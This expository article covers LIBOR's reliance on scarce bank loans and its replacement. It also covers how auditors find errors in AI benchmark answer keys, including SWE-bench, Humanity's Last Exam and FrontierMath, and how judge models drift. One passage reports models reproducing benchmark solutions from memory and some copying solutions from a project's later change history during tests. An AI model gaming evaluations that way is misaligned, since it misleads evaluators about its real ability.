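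One possible remedy was to average the rates on several days of loans. *A Sampling-Window Approach to Transactions-Based Libor Fixing* (Duffie, Skeie and Vickery, 2013) examined periods such as the previous ten business days. If loans are equal in size and their random errors are independent, an average of ten has about a third of the noise of a single loan. But the average lags behind the market. If market rates jump by 0.25 points today and banks make the same number of loans every day, a ten-day average rises by only 0.025 points on the first day. With only fifteen transactions a year, a ten-day window would also often be empty, since it would contain 0.6 of a transaction on average.

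### A thin market under a very large one

Duffie and Stein argue that the small number of loans was especially dangerous because so many contracts depended on them. LIBOR began as a way to price bank loans, and it suited lenders because it rose with their own borrowing costs. Derivatives traders mostly wanted to bet on general interest rates or protect themselves against rate changes, and had no particular interest in banks' credit risk. They used LIBOR anyway because its wide use made LIBOR contracts cheap and easy to trade, and each new user made the contracts more attractive to others.

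By 2014, swaps with a face value of about $100 trillion used three-month dollar LIBOR, while banks borrowed roughly $1 billion a day in the underlying market. That is a ratio of 100,000 to one, though, as Duffie and Stein acknowledge, it compares a stock of contracts with a daily flow of loans. Daily trading in dollar LIBOR derivatives was still about a thousand times the daily borrowing.

A benchmark calculated entirely from real loans could still be manipulated if the market were small. Suppose the benchmark is the volume-weighted average rate on $1 billion of three-month loans a day. A bank with derivatives that will pay it this rate on $10 billion for three months borrows $100 million at 10 basis points above the market. Its loan makes up a tenth of the day's volume, so the benchmark rises by 1 basis point. The bank pays $25,000 in extra interest and gains $250,000 on its derivatives.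 If the market had $100 billion of loans a day, the same loan would gain the bank only $2,500 on its derivatives, less than the extra interest.

This argument about incentives doesn't show how many traders would take the risk, and Duffie and Stein concede that some manipulation may be unavoidable wherever a very large derivatives market depends on a benchmark. They proposed an improved LIBOR for bank loans, calculated from a wider range of bank borrowing, and a nearly riskless rate for most derivatives, taken from a much bigger market. Switching was difficult because no trader wanted to be the first to leave the market where everyone else was trading.

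### The Wheatley Review and the IOSCO Principles

Officials first tried to repair LIBOR. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) recommended reforming the benchmark rather than replacing it, because a rushed switch could destabilise markets and lead to lawsuits over existing contracts. It also noted that use of LIBOR had not noticeably declined since the scandal. Continued use was weak evidence of LIBOR's quality if, as Duffie and Stein argue, people used it mainly because others did.

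Most of the review's ten recommendations concerned the banks' submissions. Banks were to support their figures with transaction data, keep records of their trades and undergo outside audits. Each bank's figures were to be published three months late, so that a high figure would no longer be taken that same morning as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

But the review also counted transactions for each combination of currency and loan length, found very few for many of them, and recommended dropping the rates that trade data could not support. LIBOR then consisted of 150 rates (10 currencies at 15 loan lengths each). The review estimated that this could fall to 20, but 35 remained after the cuts.

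In July 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO, 2013) published 19 principles for all kinds of financial benchmarks. Four apply directly when a benchmark's underlying market is disappearing.

- **Data sufficiency (Principle 7).** A benchmark needs an active market with real transactions between independent parties. Judgement may fill in on a quiet day, but only if the active market exists.
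- **Ranking of inputs (Principle 8).** Where a benchmark uses submissions, the submitter's own transactions generally come first. Then come other transactions in the same market, transactions in related markets, firm bids and offers, and finally expert judgement.
- **Periodic review (Principle 10).** The administrator should check whether the market has shrunk or changed so much that it can no longer support a credible benchmark.
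- **Transition (Principle 13).** The administrator should have a written plan for ending the benchmark, and should encourage users to put a replacement rate in their contracts.

The weak point is the term "active market", which IOSCO deliberately left for each administrator to interpret. The organisation that publishes a benchmark therefore decides whether the market is active enough to justify publishing it.

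### The legal test of representativeness

*Regulation (EU) 2016/1011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Benchmarks Regulation, requires the administrator of a critical benchmark such as LIBOR to assess every two years whether the benchmark can still measure "the underlying market or economic reality". If a supervised bank announces that it will stop submitting, the administrator must send the regulator a new assessment within 14 days. In both cases the regulator then makes its own assessment.

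The FCA can also compel banks, for a limited time, to submit estimates of the price of a loan, but under the regulation it cannot oblige them to trade.

Banks disliked submitting estimates they could not check, and Bailey feared that if one left, others would follow. Most of those he consulted thought moving to other rates would take four or five years, longer than the law then allowed him to compel submissions. So he asked all 20 panel banks to stay voluntarily until the end of 2021. He also wanted a known end date because in Switzerland everyone had expected a rate called TOIS to disappear, but serious work on replacing it began only after a date was set.

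In *LIBOR transition and contractual fallbacks* (Schooling Latter, 2019), the FCA's director of markets explained how the authority would apply the test. It would consider how many banks remained on a panel, which ones they were and how active they were in the market, but it had no fixed minimum number. He noted that the FCA had authorised ICE in April 2018, so it did not regard the shortage of transactions as severe enough to fail the test.

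LIBOR thus passed a legal test for being representative less than a year after its regulator had questioned whether the market it was meant to represent existed. The FCA had strong reasons for caution, since a sudden failure would have left trillions of dollars of contracts without an agreed interest rate. But the date LIBOR officially became unrepresentative depended on when the banks left, so it is weak evidence of when the loans became too scarce.

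The checks on LIBOR fall into two groups.

| Check | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Rules for submitters, trade records and outside audits | Quality of submissions |
| Comparison of submissions with the bank's own transactions | Quality of submissions |
| Ranking of inputs | Quality of submissions |
| Transaction counts for each currency and loan length | Whether the target still existed |
| IOSCO's data sufficiency and periodic review | Whether the target still existed |
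| Two-yearly legal assessment, repeated when a bank leaves | Whether the benchmark could still measure the target |

A bank could pass every check in the first group without having borrowed for months. The ranking of inputs comes closest to connecting the two groups, because an administrator who records how often submitters resort to the lowest-ranked inputs will see that the market is shrinking.

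### Fallbacks and synthetic LIBOR

By early 2021 most of the panel banks for every LIBOR rate had given notice that they would leave. On 5 March the FCA (2021) announced the end of all 35 rates. Twenty-four would stop after 31 December 2021 and two more after 30 June 2023. The other nine (the one-, three- and six-month rates in sterling, yen and dollars) would become permanently unrepresentative on one of those dates, even if they were still published.

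The announcement had immediate effects because many contracts contained a fallback, a clause that names a replacement rate and the event that triggers the switch. The obvious event is the end of publication. Schooling Latter had argued that contracts should also switch when the regulator declared the rate unrepresentative, because publication might continue after the panel had become too small. ICE's policy even allowed it to repeat the last available figure for some days before it stopped publishing.

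The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, designed the standard fallback for derivatives. The fallback compounds a nearly riskless overnight rate over the period of the loan and adds a fixed margin, calculated from the past gap between that rate and LIBOR. If the overnight rate compounds to 4.00% over three months and the past gap was 0.25 points, the contract pays 4.25%. The FCA's statement fixed the margins for every LIBOR rate that day, as Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021) explains. Schooling Latter (2021) reported that 12,500 firms had already signed up to ISDA's terms.

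Some bonds and loans were too hard to amend, so the FCA compelled ICE to publish synthetic LIBOR for them. This rate combined a forward-looking version of the riskless rate with the same fixed margin and used no submissions. The FCA considered it a fair approximation of what the panels would have produced, but said it did not represent the market and banned its use in new contracts. The yen version ended in 2022 and the last sterling rate in March 2024. ICE published the last three dollar rates for the final time on 30 September 2024, and LIBOR then ceased permanently.

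### The debate over bank credit risk

The main objection to the new rates is that they leave out bank credit risk. The dollar replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is the cost of borrowing overnight against US Treasury securities. In a banking crisis, SOFR may fall while banks pay more to borrow without collateral. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, three-month LIBOR rose by about one percentage point relative to expected overnight rates. A bank that funded $1 billion of loans with three-month unsecured borrowing and charged customers a nearly riskless rate plus a fixed margin would have lost about $10 million a year from that change.

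Bowman and his co-authors would expect the damage to be small, because banks now get so little of their money from this source. If it supplies 3% of a bank's liabilities, a rise of one percentage point in its cost raises the bank's overall funding cost by only 0.03 points.

They also tested whether LIBOR had followed banks' costs better than the alternatives did. They measured each US bank's cost as total interest paid divided by total liabilities, then correlated quarterly changes in this cost with four market rates over five-year periods. Because SOFR began only in 2018, they used similar older rates for earlier years.

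| Banks and period | LIBOR | SOFR, previous quarter | SOFR, current quarter | Expected federal funds rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, 2001–2006 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Largest, 2006–2011 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Largest, 2014–2019 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Others, 2001–2006 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Others, 2006–2011 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Others, 2014–2019 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

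The expected federal funds rate, a forecast of overnight rates taken from futures prices, beat LIBOR in every row, though sometimes by only 0.01. SOFR did much worse than LIBOR for the largest banks during the crisis when measured over the current quarter. It did better when measured over the previous quarter, perhaps partly because a bank's average cost also responds late to changes in market rates.

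The results support the claim that LIBOR had no general advantage, but they don't fully answer the objection. Bowman and colleagues could measure only the average cost of all a bank's funding, including cheap deposits, while a bank in a crisis may care more about the cost of the next dollar it borrows. They also had little data on the foreign banks that depend more heavily on unsecured dollar borrowing.

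Bailey questioned whether borrowers should carry this risk, since a company or a homeowner gains nothing from paying more interest when banks get weaker. A lender can charge a higher fixed margin instead, but it then has to guess how much a crisis will cost.

Some firms tried to restore the credit component with new "credit-sensitive" rates, but these also relied on a thin market. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that Bloomberg's version, BSBY, was supposed to support trillions of dollars of contracts but drew on less than $10 billion of transactions a day (Schroeder, 2021, *U.S. regulators urge financial firms to quickly ditch Libor rate benchmarks*). In July 2023 the FCA repeated that it did not want users to move to such rates (statement reproduced in FISD's *FCA Update*). Bloomberg stopped publishing BSBY in November 2024.

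As of 2026, regulators have largely achieved what they wanted in dollars and sterling, where nearly riskless rates have replaced LIBOR. Elsewhere, benchmarks with a bank credit component remain in use, and EU Monitor lists EURIBOR and its Polish, Swedish and Norwegian counterparts among the EU's critical benchmarks. It is less clear how much banks that lend at SOFR would lose in a crisis like that of 2008. The Federal Reserve's comparison can't show this because it ended in 2019, when most loans still used LIBOR.

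## Auditing a dataset of correct answers

An answer key is easier to check than LIBOR submissions, most of which described loans that never took place. The questions and stored answers remain available, so an expert can work through any of them again. Auditors choose which items to review, have experts judge them without seeing the stored answers, and settle the disagreements. They then estimate how much of the key is wrong and regrade the AI systems on a corrected version. How they choose the items limits what they can conclude about the rest of the key, which is easy to overlook when reading a published error rate.

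### Choosing the items

The simplest way to estimate an overall error rate is to check a random sample. *SALUS* (2026), a paper on finding benchmark errors automatically, describes such a check for BIRD, a test in which models turn English questions into database queries. The researchers drew 200 of the 1,534 tasks at random, reviewed each by hand and found errors in 68, or 34%. The margin of error is about 6.6 points either way (1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 200)), so the rate for the whole set is probably between 27% and 41%. BIRD's maintainers had also reviewed tasks by hand, but the corrections they published in November 2025 left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

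Random sampling requires checking many items when errors are rare, so many auditors start with the items that strong systems fail. These items should be mislabelled more often than average. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice. About 11.1% of the original labels in its 50,000-image test are wrong. Among the images that all 66 standard classifiers failed, 61% had a wrong label.

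But a sample with a high error rate can still miss most of the errors in the dataset. The share of all errors that a sample contains is its error rate times the share of the dataset it covers, divided by the dataset's overall error rate.

| Images reviewed | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |
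| Missed by one typical classifier | 25% | 28% | 63% |
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |

To find 100 wrong labels, a reviewer has to check about 900 random images, or about 160 of the images that every classifier missed. These are the better place to look for a few bad items to repair quickly. But they contain only about a fifth of the wrong labels, and their 61% error rate doesn't apply to the whole test.

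### Patterns in right and wrong answers

Auditors can also look for questions that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, borrow this idea from the theory of school examinations. They assume that each model has a single ability θ, that each question has a difficulty z, and that the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z)). A model one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it 27% of the time. So on a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should do better than models that do badly on it.

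A wrong entry in the answer key can make weak models score better than strong ones on a question. Suppose five strong and five weak models answer a question whose stored answer is a common mistake. If four weak models and one strong model make the mistake and earn the point, the correlation between being a strong model and earning the point is −0.6. If four strong models and one weak one had earned it, the correlation would be +0.6. Truong and colleagues correlated the results on each question with those on every other question, and gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks.

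On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of those questions (42 of 50) had a real flaw. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the expert found 16 flawed questions that an earlier careful revision had missed. Many of the flaws were in the grading software. For example, one question had the right stored answer, $7, but the software marked $7.00 wrong.

The 84% is the share of flagged questions that were flawed, so it doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed. On GSM8K, where an earlier revision had identified 88 bad questions, no single statistic found them all. The method also needs results from a variety of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can also flag sound questions that depend on a skill the rest of the test doesn't need. It can't be used on a question that every model fails, because there is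 no variation to correlate. An audit of universal failures would catch that question, which is a good reason to use both methods.

### Errors that models have learned

Both methods have trouble when the models reproduce the errors in the answer key. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, 2026) reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. A classifier that put every page in its true category would therefore score about 89.5%, but the best published score is 98.8%.

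Classifiers can exceed 89.5% because they learn from 320,000 training pages that contain the same kinds of mistakes. If labelers regularly put one type of page in the wrong category, a classifier learns to do the same. Larson and Leach also found that 35.2% of the test pages had a near-duplicate among the training pages, and that the identification codes stamped on most pages were enough to classify them with 69% accuracy.

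Automated error detection usually flags an item when a confident model disagrees with its label. On RVL-CDIP's 40,000 test pages, a classifier with 98.8% accuracy disagrees with only 480 labels. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole set, about 4,200 labels are wrong. Even if all 480 disagreements were labeling errors, the detector would find only about 11% of the total. This method works well for random errors, which a model can't learn, but badly for consistent ones. Finding the rest would require people to check the pages against a definition of each category.

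### Reviewing without the stored answer

RVL-CDIP never came with definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write them before they could count errors. Their 10.5% error rate depends on those definitions, and an auditor with a broader definition of a letter would get a different figure.

Reviewers should also work without seeing the stored answer, because seeing it makes it easier to convince themselves that it is correct. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did this for a benchmark in which a system decides which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of AI systems flagged 363 of its 4,917 items as suspicious. Three professional lexicographers then chose a meaning for each flagged item, or answered that none fitted, without seeing the stored label or each other's choices. In the sentence "The study focuses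 on a microbe found on Earth", the stored label for "study" was the activity of investigating. All three lexicographers chose the written report, and the next sentence of the text supported their choice.

The review was not completely blind. Because some words had many candidate meanings, the screen highlighted those that earlier annotators or the AI systems had found plausible. The reviewers were told that a highlight was not a hint, but it may still have influenced them.

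Reviewers of a programming benchmark have to see the answer key, because the key is a set of tests and they must judge whether those tests are fair. They can still form an opinion before they learn why someone suspects the item. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the engineers who audited the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro studied the task, the tests and the model solution before looking at the automated analysis. But an automated filter had flagged every task they received, so they may have expected to find faults. Including some unflagged tasks would have let the auditors measure how often the engineers judged an ordinary task to be broken.

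Reviewers also need to record the source of each failure, because correcting the answer key won't fix errors in the grading software. Ansari and colleagues distinguished between mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grading software, and faults in the question or answer key. On PHYBench, a physics benchmark, the software accounted for 40 of the 56 failures they examined. In one of them, the model answered P/(3√6) and the software gave no credit, although the key's answer, √6P/18, is equal.

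### Settling disputes

Philippov and colleagues decided in advance that a meaning would become an item's label if at least two of the three reviewers chose it. They would remove the item from the benchmark if two or more reviewers said that no meaning fitted, or if all three chose differently. All three agreed on 124 of the 363 items, and two agreed on another 183. The team removed the other 56. Of the items they kept, 211 received a new label.

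A rule like this produces a usable answer key, but it can't settle a disputed question. This problem is behind a disagreement over Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that about 29% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The benchmark's team then ran its own check and reported 18%, which it described as a rate of disagreement among experts.

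A disagreement rate can be higher than the error rate because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10% of questions and a reviewer is independently wrong on 9%. The reviewer rejects a wrong answer on about 9% of all questions and a correct answer on another 8%. They therefore disagree on at least 17% of questions, although only 10% of the key's answers are wrong. The disagreement rate can also be lower than the error rate, if the reviewer and the person who wrote the key learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Even careful work can leave a lot of uncertainty about the error rate. Two relabellings of ImageNet put its error rate at 11.1% and 15.7%.

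*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated errors from unresolved questions. Its reviewers accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Among the biology and medicine questions that had failed the initial check, they judged 38% of the answers wrong and left only about 3% undecided. If the reviewers were right, this suggests that most of the problems in that subject were errors rather than differences of opinion. In physics, by contrast, they left about two-thirds of the answers undecided.

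The physicists who worked with Ansari and colleagues were more decisive about the same subject. They blamed the benchmark for 86 of the 98 failures they examined. But they counted an ambiguous question or a missing assumption as a benchmark error, so their figure includes questions that Zhai and colleagues might have called uncertain. Neither approach is wrong, and a system shouldn't lose marks on an ambiguous question under either one, but the 86 faulty questions do not necessarily all have wrong reference answers.

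### From faulty items to a score ceiling

SWE-bench Verified shows how an audit of selected items can support a statement about a whole benchmark. It has 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To pass a task, a model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests, which come from the programmers' own fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound.

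OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One description asked for a fix to one bug, but the tests checked three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

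The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model can pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it can pass at most 418 tasks, a score of 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so such a model could gain at most 2.7 of the remaining 19.1 points. A system that scored 90% would have to pass 450 tasks, including at least 32 of the faulty ones.

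The ceiling is approximate. OpenAI called the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible, and a model may sometimes guess a name that the description doesn't mention or fix more than it requires. A score of 85% would therefore be weak evidence that a model had some knowledge of the hidden tests, but the further a score rises above 84%, the harder it is to explain without such knowledge.

Before this audit, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. That would be 25 to 50 tasks, which would limit scores to 90% to 95%. The original reviewers had approved all 82 tasks that OpenAI later rejected. A test that is too narrow is hard to spot until someone writes a correct solution that fails it, and o3's repeated attempts showed the auditors where to look.

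### Contamination

The faulty tasks also helped to reveal contamination. A model can pass a sound task by either remembering the solution or working it out, but remembering is a large advantage when the tests require a name that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled when the software's developers had introduced that parameter. It could have learned this from public release notes without ever seeing the benchmark, but this would affect its score in the same way.

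If all 31 passes depended on such knowledge, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. Memory probably also helped on sound tasks, where nobody can separate it from skill, so its total contribution could be more than 6.2 points.

OpenAI also had its GPT-5 model question three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or solutions word for word. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The transcripts show that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

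OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, less than five months later, after the audit described above. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined them, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 as broken. The human engineers, five to a task, labelled 249 as broken.

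If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best models had already exceeded both. But some broken tasks had weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers saw this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if a model passed all of these, the highest possible score would rise only to about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'.

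Lucky guesses, mistakes by the reviewers or leaked solutions could explain the rest of the gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in June after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's record of later changes. Such copying happens during the test, not in training, and evaluators can prevent it. Epoch AI, for example, deletes the later history from each project before running SWE-bench Verified.

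The figures from these audits are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | How chosen | Faulty | What this implies for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 200 of 1,534 | At random | 68 | About 34% faulty, with a margin of 6.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 often failed them | 82 | At least 16% faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | Automated filter | 200 or 249 | At least 27% or 34% faulty |
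| Word meanings | 363 of 4,917 | AI panel disputed the label | 267 | At least 5% faulty |

Each "at least" figure depends on the reviewers' verdicts being right. Only the random sample gives an estimate with a known margin of error.

### Errors that favor the system

Auditing only the failures finds the errors that lower a system's score but misses those that raise it, which is a more serious drawback than an incomplete count. Nobody audited the 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 solved consistently. If the tests for one of those tasks were too weak, o3 could have passed them every time with a wrong solution.

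Suppose a system passes 800 of 1,000 questions. Auditors review all 200 failures and find 60 in which the system was right and the key was wrong. If they stop there, they raise its score from 80% to 86%. Suppose they also check a random sample of 100 of the 800 passes and find that 5 of those answers are wrong. That suggests about 40 of the 800 are wrong, so the system answered about 820 questions correctly and its score should be about 82%. Reviewing only the failures would have overstated the score by about four percentage points.

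Because the sample of 100 passes is small, the true rate of wrong passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%, which would put the corrected score between about 77% and 85%. That range is enough to show that 86% is too high, but the auditors would need a larger sample to be sure that the system had improved on its original 80%. Even if they had found no wrong passes, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%, or 24 questions.

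Random controls also help check the reviewers. If the reviewers see failures and passes in mixed order, without knowing which is which, they can't lean towards excusing the system. When reviewers find faults in half of the failures, the auditor can also check whether they find faults just as often in the passes.

Random controls would also show whether different kinds of error have different causes. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro reported weak tests more than twice as often as the AI agents did on the same tasks. A filter that looks mainly at failed attempts will catch few weak tests, because weak tests let wrong solutions pass. It is unknown how many of the 445 unflagged tasks have weak tests.

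### AI models as auditors

AI models have made audits much cheaper and can find errors that people overlook. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that early human reviews found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and had people review them.

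Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a higher final count, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, for a total of 147 out of 350 (42%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A problem that takes a specialist several days to solve also takes a long time to check, so it isn't surprising that the first reviewers missed so many errors.

AI auditors can also miss many labeling errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a human annotator found that about 10% of the labels in one collection of difficult photographs were wrong, while two AI models that judged the same collection put the figure at only 4%.

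The greater risk is that a model's errors end up in the key. Suppose a key has 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and a model answers 940 questions correctly. On 10 of its 60 mistakes, the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, so it doesn't dispute those entries and they stay wrong. It disputes the other 40 wrong entries, and reviewers correct them. But it also disputes 50 correct entries, and its explanations persuade reviewers to change 10 of them to its wrong answers.

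The audit has reduced the number of wrong entries from 50 to 20, and all 20 now match the model's own answers. The model's score rises from 91.0% to 96.0%, although its true accuracy is 94%. A rival model that is also 94% accurate, but makes unrelated mistakes, rises from about 89.3% to 92.1%. Although the answer key is now more accurate, the gap between the two equally accurate models has grown from 1.7 points to 3.9.

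Blind review makes people less likely to replace a correct entry with the model's wrong answer, but it can't find errors that the model and the key share. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own audit, where reviewers could change a label only if the AI panel had disputed it. Every correction therefore moved the key towards an answer that at least one leading model had favoured. They found that models from outside the panel, including a family released after the panel had done its work, also gained from the corrections. This is good evidence that the corrections didn't merely reflect the panel's habits, though models from different companies also share many mistakes.

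The comparison is also useful when a developer audits a benchmark on which it competes. Zhai and several colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. After their revision of Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, while six models from other companies gained between 7.8 and 11.5, so there is no sign that the revision favored Qwen. A stronger check would be to have people who haven't seen any model's answer review a random sample of entries that no model disputed, because they could find errors that all the models share.

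### Rescoring

After correcting the key, the auditors regrade every system on the same items. They can repair faulty items or remove them, and removal can change a score a lot even when the system gets no more answers right. When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from the 202 in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the test became shorter. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 (47.3% of 202) to about 91 (78.7% of the remaining 116).

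That may still be the fairer score, if the removed questions had no defensible answer. But the physicists examined only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Nobody reviewed the other 104, so any question that the model had passed because of a faulty key stayed in the test. This selection can also distort comparisons, because removing one model's failures lowers that model's total very little, while its rivals may lose answers that had been marked correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by about 7.5 correct answers and GPT-5.6-Sol's by about 4.

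Ansari and colleagues used a better design for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials. They reviewed every problem, whether or not the model had passed it, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Since only one problem was removed, most of that rise must come from additional correct answers, though the repairs may also have made some questions clearer than their writers intended.

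Regrading can also show that the questions were not the main problem. On CritPt, another physics benchmark, Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues worked out their own answers to 56 of them, and the model scored 82.6% against these before any questions were changed. Even if it failed the other 14, it would score about 66% on the full set. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation.

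The change in score can also help to estimate how many questions had faults that could affect grading. Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 questions, or 46% of Humanity's Last Exam, but some needed changes only to the explanation, which doesn't affect grading. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole test. If the other questions contributed nothing to the gain, those with a changed wording or answer make up about 26% of the test (9.95/38.0). Most other models' results imply nearly the same share. So about a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect a score, and a further group remained uncertain.

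Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose from about 35% before the benchmark was corrected to 72.5% afterward. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of those 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 31 unchanged. A model that solves 72.5% of sound problems would be expected to score about 45% on the old version if it got no credit for the faulty ones. The reported 35% is lower, but with so few problems the ten-point difference could be chance, and the two scores come from different leaderboards that may have used different settings. Errors in the answer key can explain most of the increase, but these figures are too rough to show exactly how much.

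Corrections affect rankings less predictably than scores. Epoch AI found that every model's score on FrontierMath went up, but their order stayed similar. Truong and colleagues report that on GSM8K, where most models were already close to a perfect score, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after an earlier team revised the questions. When the real differences between systems are smaller than the number of faulty items, those items can determine the order.

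## Checking a model used as a judge

A judge model's verdicts don't exist until it grades something, so an evaluator can test only a sample of them, whereas an auditor can read every entry in an answer key. The test result holds for the version, prompt and kind of output tested. It can go out of date if the judge changes, or if the systems it grades change while the judge stays fixed. Regrading an anchor set, which is a fixed set of outputs, can reveal a change in the judge but not a change in the systems.

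### When the judge changes

Editing a judge's instructions can change scores as much as a new model can. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT graded the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge. The average score was 0 out of 10 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. Eight outputs is a tiny sample, but the scores covered the whole scale. The paper recommends keeping the versions of both prompt and judge fixed, and never pooling scores across versions.

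Unannounced changes can be much smaller and harder to notice. Li simulated one by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of gradings. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that had released a new version of its product that week would probably have mistaken the rise for an improvement in the product.

Evaluators also replace judges on purpose, usually hoping that a newer or larger model will grade better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases from MiniMax as judges. The judges graded four datasets with human labels. On the three datasets where a judge picks the better of two answers, the researchers made 18 comparisons between a model and the next larger or newer one. Only two gains remained statistically significant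 after correction for the number of tests, and both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the second smallest. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference.

The other upgrades may still have helped, since a gain of one or two points is too small to detect with a few hundred pairs. Judges with equal accuracy can also give different verdicts. Suppose a new judge grades 900 pairs, corrects 70 of the old judge's mistakes and makes 60 new ones. Accuracy rises by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, but 130 verdicts (14%) have changed. If the 60 new mistakes mostly favor one company's systems, the ranking can change too.

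The benefit of upgrading the judge also depended on the dataset. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is often written to look better, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 67.8% for the largest, which is about 19 times the size. On PandaLM, a set of more ordinary comparisons, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.9% between the same two models. No judge was best on all four datasets, so an evaluator has to test a new judge on the kind of output it will grade.

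The software that runs a judge can also affect its measured accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, one pair's accuracy rose by 24 points to 89.7%. But the software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't log how often that happened, so the researchers don't credit the debate with the improvement.

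### Agreement beyond chance

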